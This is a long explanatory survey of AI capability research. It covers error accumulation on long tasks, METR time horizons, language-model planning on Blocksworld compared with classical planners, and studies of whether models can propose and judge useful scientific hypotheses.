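Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the pⁿ model. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of previous turns. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they inserted more. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It makes some sense in a program trained to continue text, because text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them.

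Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but reasoning models were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes. They could also do far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, could do more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If the GPT-5 figure uses the paper's usual 50% success standard, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.97% under the pⁿ model.

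This is strong evidence against a general limit of a few hundred steps. It doesn't show that GPT-5 could solve every problem of that length, because each step in adding up a list needs very little from earlier steps beyond the running total.

### From steps to hours

Most useful work can't be divided neatly into steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. It gives agents software, cybersecurity and other tasks and fits a curve to their success rates at different lengths. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve reaches 50%. The time horizon also depends on the agent's tools and planning, so it measures much more than written reasoning.

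METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, few of which are long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that the time a human needs for one of METR's software tasks is a good predictor of whether a model will succeed at it, but that jumps in the horizon between 2 and 30 minutes should be interpreted differently from jumps elsewhere.

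A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate the horizon for higher rates. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. The 80% horizon should then be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it.

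METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes. If its failure rate were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The same assumption gives a 99% horizon of 51 seconds.

People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12. At a constant failure rate, success would halve every 1.5 hours, falling to 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but the slower decline could also arise because the data mix people of different abilities.

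Ord later changed his mind about agents too, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change, and found that the rate appeared to decline as a task went on. If so, agents do better than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, which was shorter than expected, fits this pattern.

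But the failure rate across a set of tasks can fall over time even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half 4 hours, and the failure rate never changes within a task. The overall success rate is 50% at 45 minutes. A single constant failure rate that matched this result would predict 6% at three hours, but the actual rate is 30% because the agent still succeeds at many of the easier tasks.

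*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates at different lengths can't distinguish these explanations, and suggests using repeated runs of the same task instead. If every task has a constant failure rate, and long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, then two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as a single run of an hour-long task. In METR's older data, both runs succeeded more often than this for five leading models. The agents tended to succeed repeatedly at some tasks and fail repeatedly at others.

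Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of what the curve seemed to show. It could also mean that the time a task takes a human is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an agent. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Testing agents on the same task at several lengths could separate the two explanations.

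## Can the models plan?

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that turns one situation into a desired one. GPT-4 solved only about a third of a set of simple problems about stacking blocks, and almost none when the actions had meaningless names. By 2026, the best language models could solve about as many hard planning problems as specialised planning programs, but they cost far more to run and their plans weren't guaranteed to work.

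### What a planning problem is

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end.

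The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes its four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and Y is clear |
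| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and Y is clear | X is on Y, Y is no longer clear, and the hand is empty |

Suppose C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

```
Start        Goal

              A
C             B
A   B         C
```

A greedy solver would start with the first part of the goal. It would take C off A, put C down, and stack A on B. That takes four actions, but B now has A on top of it, so the solver can't move B onto C without undoing its work. Starting with the second part doesn't help either, because stacking B on C right away leaves A at the bottom of the pile. The shortest correct plan has six actions:

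1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The solver has to uncover A, deal with B, and then come back to A. Trying every possibility soon takes a lot of computation, since three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501 and ten have almost 59 million. Classical planners are programs that search through such arrangements, using rules of thumb to decide which to try first.

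### GPT-4 and the blocks

PlanBench is a set of planning tests that a group at Arizona State University introduced in 2022. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. They described the rules and each problem in plain English, then translated GPT-4's plan into a formal language. A program called VAL checked action by action whether the plan was valid.

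GPT-4 solved 206 problems when the prompt included a solved example and 210 when it didn't, about 35% in each case. Asking it to write out the state before each action raised the total only to 214. In Logistics, another domain, where trucks and planes deliver packages, it solved at most 14% of the problems.

Fifty people also tried one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 of them (78%) found a valid plan. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, but even 65% is far above GPT-4's score.

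To diagnose the failures, Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked the plans under much looser rules, where every action was always possible and no fact ever became false. A greedy solver would pass this test, because it could stack B on C even with A still on B. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed. Under these rules, a plan fails only if some part of the goal is never achieved, which means that many of GPT-4's errors involved more than putting actions in the wrong order.

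### Meaningless names

Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but renames the actions and conditions. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The prompt still states all the rules, and a classical planner does exactly as well as before. GPT-4 solved 1 of the 600 problems without an example and 26 with one. When random strings replaced the names, it solved none without an example and 12 with one.

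This test works like a counterfactual task, except that only the names change. The misleading meanings of words like "attack" can't be the main cause of GPT-4's drop in performance, since replacing them with random strings made the task no easier. The drop shows that GPT-4's success on ordinary Blocksworld depended heavily on what it already knew about stacking things. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that it was matching patterns rather than reasoning from the rules.

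In a follow-up experiment reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the translation from the mystery words back to the ordinary ones. GPT-4 could then have translated the problem, solved it and translated the plan back, which should have brought its score close to 35%, but it scored only 10%. Language models are good at translation, so GPT-4 seems to have had trouble combining translation with planning, which is a different problem from relying on recall.

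People would probably find Mystery Blocksworld harder too, but the 2023 study has human scores only for the ordinary version. I think GPT-4's lower score on Mystery Blocksworld is strong evidence that it needed familiar content, and weaker evidence that it was only retrieving plans it had seen.

### Planning a trip

*TravelPlanner* (2024) tests a more practical kind of planning. It contains 1,225 requests for travel plans. For each one, an agent has to look up information and choose transport, places to stay, restaurants and attractions. The main constraints are those set by the user, such as a budget, and those of common sense, such as including a variety of attractions.

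Models did extremely badly. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.7% with the best prompting methods. Even with all the necessary information in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 4.4% on a set of 180 requests, so finding information wasn't the only difficulty.

A plan fails if it breaks even one constraint, just as an ARC answer fails if one cell is wrong, so these low scores don't mean that nearly all the plans were nonsense. A traveller might be happy with some of the failed plans, particularly if their only fault was a lack of variety.

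The test also leaves out much of what a travel agent does. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which the model must also draw out preferences the user hasn't stated and recognise requests it can't fulfil.

### The case for an outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, drew a general conclusion from results like these. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own. They give several reasons:

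- The fixed amount of computation per token rules out reasoning in any principled way.
- Knowing what plans usually look like is different from being able to assemble one that works. A model can write a plausible wedding plan because nobody checks whether each step is possible.
- GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. When it criticised its own answers to a map-colouring type of puzzle, its score fell, because it failed to recognise correct answers and went on to replace them.

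Their alternative, LLM-Modulo, gives the checking to other programs:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A set of checkers tests it. Some test hard requirements such as preconditions or the budget, and others can judge matters of style.
3. If a hard check fails, the system tells the model what went wrong and asks for another plan.
4. The system outputs a plan only when it has passed every hard check.

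In the 2023 study, VAL checked GPT-4's plans for 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had previously failed. VAL could reject bad plans, but GPT-4 still had to come up with good ones. Within 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of the problems (82%), after an average of 3.7 rounds. If those 50 were typical of its failures, GPT-4 with a checker would solve about 88% of the whole set. It also solved 70% of the problems it had failed in Logistics, but only 10% in Mystery Blocksworld.

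The design also needs someone to build the checker. For Blocksworld this requires a complete formal description of the actions, and anyone who has that can give it to a classical planner instead of using a language model. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a planner is far more efficient in such cases. They see LLM-Modulo as more useful for problems that no planner covers, where people can still write separate checks for costs, timing and so on, perhaps with a language model's help. The guarantee then covers only what those checks test, so a plan can pass all of them and still fail for a reason nobody thought to include.

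The obvious reply to the argument about computation per token is that a model can use a chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues respond that this changes the original prompt. That objection seems irrelevant if the model writes the chain itself, because the user still gives it only the problem. GPT-4 gained little from writing out its steps, but this doesn't show that other models would gain as little.

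### What changed with o1

The same group tested OpenAI's first reasoning models within days of their release. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each system solved without a worked example.

| System | Type | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4-era model | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4-era model | 213 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-era model | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4-era model | 376 | 5 |
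| o1-mini | Reasoning model | 340 | 115 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning model | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward | Classical planner | 600 | 600 |

With random strings for names, o1-preview still solved 224, far more than GPT-4, which is hard to explain as recall of familiar plans. Valmeekam and colleagues, who had called earlier models approximate retrievers, now described o1 as an approximate reasoner and a new kind of system. This limits the claim that language models can't plan to the older kind. But o1 is also a language model in the ordinary sense, so part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a language model.

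A more substantial objection was that o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. Given its score on the original set, a constant error rate per step would predict a much higher score. The larger problems have more blocks to keep track of and more ways to go wrong. o1-preview also seemed to have a limit on how much it could write, which may have lowered its score.

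The researchers then made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory requirement to the goal. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible. In 54 cases it produced a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, and in the other 19 it returned an empty plan. With random names, it recognised 16% of impossible problems and called 11.5% of solvable ones impossible.

o1-preview was also expensive, at $42 per 100 problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took a fraction of a second per problem on a personal computer.

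*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding a checker raised o1-preview's score on the larger Blocksworld problems from 24% to 98% within seven rounds, while the total cost rose from $52 to $139. On the 180 travel requests, its score rose from 10% to 65%. A checker also helped a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, match o1-mini on a calendar-scheduling test. GPT-4o-mini reached 97% for $2.48 in up to 50 rounds, while o1-mini alone scored 94% for $2.70.

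### Current models against classical planners

The problems in PlanBench are now too easy to separate the best models from classical planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 new tasks, generated for the study, in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks or passengers. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, while the planners had 30 minutes per task and 8 GiB of memory. The plan validator VAL checked the models' plans.

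| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the tracks of the 2023 competition, is small and depends on the choice of domains. Gemini did much better at making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 of 45 tasks, against 23) but much worse at coordinating planetary rovers (16 against 31). Using the best of the study's three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks. Still, the result refutes the claim that language models can't plan on their own, at least if planning means producing valid plans.

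The results with random names are also more informative here than they were in 2023. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised the original domain from its structure in Blocksworld and three others, but never in the remaining four. If its performance depended on recognising a familiar domain, the random names should have lowered its score most in the four it never recognised, but it solved only seven fewer tasks in total in each group of four. The random names did make it write much more, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports similarly long reasoning from the open model QwQ-32B, which typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem.

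Researchers at Google DeepMind make a stronger claim. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, report that Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks, while classical planners failed at about 25. In most of their problems, each stack contains at most one block that belongs in the goal tower, so the length of the shortest plan is easy to calculate:

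C = Σ 2d(b) + 2(k − 1),

where k is the number of goal blocks and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block after the first. If one goal block has seven blocks on top of it and another has three, the shortest plan takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per action when it succeeded, which suggests that it worked through the plan step by step.

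This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the planners had only 60 seconds per problem and the problems are large but simple. Clearing one stack never interferes with another, so they leave out the kind of conflict in the three-block example above. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each stack, Gemini's valid plans were about 25 to 35% longer than necessary. The paper's figures also don't fit its claim of near-perfect optimality. Gemini solved about 58% of the simpler problems with many goal blocks, but only 21% with the shortest possible plan.

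### Length, cost and guarantees

Plan length alone is no longer much of an obstacle. Corrêa and colleagues found several valid plans of more than 200 steps among the models' answers, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for an elevator carrying passengers. But that task is very repetitive, and models do worse when they have to search. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a grid and can get them permanently stuck, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Corrêa and colleagues also report that classical planners keep a clear advantage at finding shortest plans.

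Planning from pictures is harder still. On *Plan-Bench* (2026), a visual test unrelated to the similarly named PlanBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.8 overall and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.4.

Classical planners still need far less computing power than language models. A classical planner often finds a plan in seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. The difference matters more to a company that needs a new delivery schedule every few minutes than to one that needs a single plan.

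Language models also can't guarantee that a plan is valid, or that they will find a valid plan if one exists. A checker can stop the system from ever outputting an invalid plan, but it can't make the model find a valid one. Corrêa and colleagues count only valid plans, so their results don't show whether newer models are better than o1-preview at recognising impossible goals.

The language model can also translate the user's request into a formal problem and give it to a classical planner. The plan is then guaranteed to be valid only for the problem as translated. If the translation omits the fact that trucks need fuel, the planner can return a route that is valid in the formal problem but too long for the truck to complete.

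## Can the models propose hypotheses worth testing?

In a 2024 blind review, experts rated a GPT-4-era model's research ideas as more novel than those of other experts. The model's advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. GPT-4 also proposed several drug combinations that did better than standard cancer treatments on one laboratory measure. The models could evidently propose some hypotheses worth testing, but neither models nor people were good at predicting which ones.

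### What makes a hypothesis worth testing

A hypothesis is worth testing if it is new, specific, plausible and refutable. "Coffee affects sleep" is neither new nor specific, and almost any result would fit it. "A cup of coffee at 4 p.m. delays sleep by at least 20 minutes" is specific enough for an experiment to refute. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a hypothesis more strictly, as a possible explanation made up of general laws and particular conditions from which the observed phenomenon follows logically.

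Novelty and plausibility pull against each other, since the most plausible claims are usually close to what people already believe. Suppose a perfectly reliable test would settle a hypothesis that has probability p of being true. The expected information from the test, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50% but only about 0.29 bits when p is 5% or 95%. An unlikely hypothesis can still be worth testing if a positive result would be important enough, but the formula doesn't account for importance.

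### From prompts, papers and data

The simplest way to get a hypothesis from a model is to ask for one. *HypoEvolve* (2026), a system that looks for new cancer treatments among existing drugs, prompts a model with a goal, criteria for a strong hypothesis and a literature review. The model must end its answer with one drug and one type of cancer, which forces it to be specific.

A more elaborate system can find the papers itself. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built an agent around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a GPT-4-era model, to propose research on language models:

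1. It retrieves up to 120 papers on a topic and ranks them by relevance and interest.
2. It generates 4,000 short ideas, with ten of the best papers in the prompt each time and a list of earlier ideas to avoid.
3. It removes ideas that are too similar to earlier ones.
4. It compares the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, and ranks them by how often they win.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas remained after the third step, even though the prompt told the model not to repeat itself. The exact number depends on the researchers' similarity threshold, but new ideas became steadily rarer as the agent generated more.

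Models can also propose hypotheses from data. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a hypothesis, such as that longer counterarguments are more persuasive, and another tests it statistically. If long arguments also contain more citations, the next hypothesis can separate the effect of length from that of citations. This guards against the common failure of mistaking one factor for another. For example, earlier methods had proposed that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" identifies Republican speakers in the US Congress, but it actually goes with whichever party holds the majority. Professors rated 88% of 25 hypotheses from the new system as moderately or strongly novel.

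A model that works from text alone tends to propose what the literature already says, because its training made it more likely to produce text like the text it had read. An early test, *Can ChatGPT be used to generate scientific hypotheses?* (2023), found that GPT-4's suggestions closely resembled current academic trends, "sometimes to an uncanny degree". Lin and colleagues argue that such models can only recombine what others have reported. This limit is less severe than it sounds, because many useful discoveries are new combinations of familiar things.

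### What expert reviewers thought

To compare the agent with people, Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers to write one idea each on a topic such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. The agent produced ideas on the same topics, using the same template. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and experts in a small trial could not tell the human ideas from the agent's.

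Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews of three sets of 49 ideas: the experts' own, those the agent ranked highest, and those that one of the study's authors picked from the agent's output. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| Rating | Experts' ideas | Agent's ideas, ranked by the agent | Agent's ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
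| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The agent's lead on novelty remained significant whether the researchers treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the unit of analysis. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could easily be due to chance.

The experts may have been capable of better ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea specifically for the study, within a ten-day limit, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. So the study compared fairly ordinary human ideas with the best of thousands from the agent. That is still a reasonable comparison for someone deciding whether to use such an agent, because the agent can generate thousands of ideas cheaply.

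More seriously, the reviewers hardly agreed with one another. When the researchers used half of the reviews to identify the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement and novelty but hardly at all with feasibility, so an exciting but unworkable idea might have scored very well.

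### What happened when people tried the ideas

The same group tested this in a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea within their preferred topics. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the agent had generated 24. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the central method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

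| Rating | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain this, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. However, people spent less time on the agent's ideas, an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for the experts' ideas.

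The experts' ideas scored higher in the end, but the difference was not statistically significant when each project counted once. It was significant on most measures when each review counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The safest conclusion is that the agent's ideas lost their early advantage, and that it isn't clear whether they were worse than the experts'.

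The fall in novelty scores is odd, because trying an idea doesn't make it less new. Either the first reviewers overrated the agent's ideas, or disappointing results made the second group less generous. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated on most measures, and the agent's ideas that scored higher on excitement before execution tended to score lower on it afterward.

### A test on cancer cells

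In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4's hypotheses in a laboratory instead of relying on ratings. They asked it for pairs of affordable drugs that would work together against MCF7, a common line of breast cancer cells, while sparing a line of non-cancerous breast cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, all made up of drugs for other conditions, such as alcoholism, high cholesterol and parasitic infections. The researchers found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although others had tested several of the drugs individually on MCF7 cells.

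The researchers gave each drug pair a synergy score, which is positive if the two drugs together do more than the stronger one alone. GPT-4 also chose two pairs of standard breast cancer drugs as positive controls and two pairs it predicted would do nothing as negative controls.

| Pair | Role | Synergy score |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole and atenolol | Hypothesis | 4.83 |
| Simvastatin and disulfiram | Hypothesis | 3.29 |
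| Dipyridamole and mebendazole | Hypothesis | 2.49 |
| Doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide | Positive control | 1.02 |
| Fulvestrant and palbociclib | Positive control | −2.59 |
| Allopurinol and omeprazole | Negative control | −3.85 |
| Atorvastatin and metronidazole | Hypothesis (lowest score) | −4.84 |
| Diphenhydramine and cetirizine | Negative control | −9.25 |

Five of the 12 pairs scored above zero, and three of those beat both positive controls. Given these results, GPT-4 proposed four more pairs, and three of them scored above zero. The researchers also retested three pairs from the first round, and all three scored above zero again. They did not retest the top-scoring pair, itraconazole and atenolol.

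Beating the positive controls is less impressive than it sounds because the score measures how much a combination adds beyond the drugs' separate effects, not how well it kills cancer cells. A very effective drug can therefore score poorly if its partner contributes little. Cyclophosphamide had no significant effect on the cells by itself, probably because it normally becomes active only in the liver. By a common rule of thumb, only scores above 10 indicate likely synergy. Only one pair, simvastatin and disulfiram, scored above 10, and only within its best dose range.

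A better baseline would be random pairs of similar drugs. Twelve of the 18 drugs in GPT-4's first set of hypotheses were toxic to MCF7 cells at some dose, so random pairs from that set might also have done fairly well. If half of such pairs scored above zero, at least three out of four would do so by chance 31% of the time.

GPT-4's explanations were also weaker than its choices. It suggested that one pair would work partly because cimetidine reduces stomach acid, which can't matter to cells in a dish, and that pair scored −3.06. It justified another by furosemide's effect on sodium reabsorption, which happens in the kidneys, yet that pair scored slightly above zero. The study shows that GPT-4 could suggest new combinations worth a cheap laboratory test, but not that it understood why they might work or that any of them would help a patient.

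### Similar ideas and missing negatives

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger survey to test whether different models propose different hypotheses. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a reasoning model to extract each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. Twenty-six models then received only the puzzle and background, and proposed their own hypotheses. The researchers sent each of the papers' authors five of these to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing the author would be to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

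The 19 models that answered without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. The five reasoning models, including o1 and o3, proposed more varied hypotheses, and model size alone did not explain the difference. The study did not establish whether reasoning models' hypotheses are as varied as scientists' hypotheses, and it included none of the leading models of late 2026.

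The models also rarely proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference. According to the paper's abstract, no model did so spontaneously. The detailed results support a slightly weaker claim, that scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses and every model did so even less often. The same was true of two research agents, at least one of which had live web access.

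Null hypotheses matter because a field can waste years on an effect that isn't there. A null hypothesis is interesting only if people had reason to expect an effect, so good ones are harder to invent than claims like "shoe size has no effect on asthma". Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely learn to propose good ones because scientists seldom publish negative results or much of what they know about failed ideas. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The models were also asked for hypotheses about a puzzle, which may itself imply that there is an effect to find.

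The ratings were around the middle of the scale in every field and lowest in social science. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so these scores can't show whether people would have done better. The scores also reflect the scientists' preference for ideas that resembled their own. When deciding which ideas to adopt, they gave an idea's probability of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty. A model trained to produce ideas they favor would probably propose more conventional ones.

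### Has the model already read the answer?

A hypothesis that seems new may come from a paper the person judging it hasn't read. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, reviewers linked to existing work in 80 of the 298 reviews to argue that an idea was not new. A literature search like the one for the drug pairs can find such work, but it can miss a paper that states the same idea in different words.

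Some benchmarks have the opposite problem because they score a model by how closely it matches a published hypothesis. One question in *ResearchBench* (2025) asks how to deliver the cancer drug dacarbazine to breast cancer cells with fewer side effects. The published answer is to attach the drug to tiny carbon particles and coat them with exosomes (small packages that cells release) from cancer cells. GPT-4o also proposed carbon particles, but embedded them in a gel that imitates glucose. Its answer was criticised for leaving out the exosomes and adding the gel. A model could therefore do very well by memorising the paper, but would lose marks for a different idea that worked just as well.

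Bao and colleagues took more precautions. They left out the preprint server arXiv because it is common in training data, and they removed background sentences that resembled the papers' hypotheses. They also searched a sample of a public training set for paragraphs from 8,000 of the papers and found four matches, all false alarms. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the search would miss paraphrases and most developers don't publish their training data.

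The best way to ensure that a model has not already seen the results it is asked to predict is to use results that did not exist when it was trained. Such a test soon becomes unreliable, because later models may have been trained on the papers reporting those results.

### Can a model pick out the best ideas?

If a model can generate thousands of hypotheses, someone has to choose among them. The evidence on whether another model could do this is mostly discouraging. The best automated judge in the 2024 study agreed with the experts' ranking of ideas 53.3% of the time, slightly less than the experts agreed with one another. The same model had distinguished accepted conference papers from rejected ones with 71.4% accuracy. It may have seen some of those decisions in training, since they were public, or completed papers may be easier to judge than ideas.

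Bao and colleagues found that the scores three language models gave to ideas never had a correlation above 0.35 with scientists' ratings. The models scored almost every idea slightly above the middle of the scale. They did better when asked which of two ideas was stronger, agreeing with scientists in 53% to 61% of cases, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

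Language models seem to be particularly weak at judging novelty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion about automated evaluators in general in their survey, *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and emphasize novelty less than experts' reviews do.

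Training a model on experts' judgements makes it better at predicting them. A fairly small model that Bao and colleagues trained on biologists' ratings picked the idea that a biologist considered more novel 69% of the time. Conference reviewers agreed with one another in 61% of comparisons, though they were judging papers rather than hypotheses. However, the execution study suggests that scientists' judgements are themselves a weak guide to which ideas will work.

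### Predicting the result

A model that could predict the results of experiments would be a better filter than one that imitates reviewers. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using 405 questions in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks what happened. They switched off web search so that models could not look up the answer.

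The 15 models tested scored between 14% and 26%, and experts in the relevant subfields scored about 20%. About 40% of the questions were multiple-choice with three or four options. If each had one correct option, a model could score at least 10% overall by guessing on these and getting everything else wrong, so the weakest models did little better than that. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but background the models wrote themselves usually lowered it.

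Models and experts differed mainly in calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments on an expert's advice, but a model's ratings wouldn't help it decide which predictions to trust.

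The models were also more accurate on the questions that experts considered predictable, but the models' confidence did not reflect this difference. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and their successors may be better calibrated.

Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, studied the easier task of judging whether a scientific claim is feasible, meaning consistent with established knowledge and with what experiments could support. The model received the claim alone, or with descriptions of relevant experiments, their results, or both. The table gives accuracy on 615 claims, with a margin of roughly three to five points on each figure.

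| Model | Claim only (%) | With experiments (%) | With results (%) | With both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 53 | 66 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 57 | 66 | 65 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 57 | 66 | 66 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that experimental results help models more than descriptions of the experiments do. This is true of most models here, but even the results made little difference, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with them. The descriptions alone clearly reduced some models' accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 48% when it was given only half of the descriptions.

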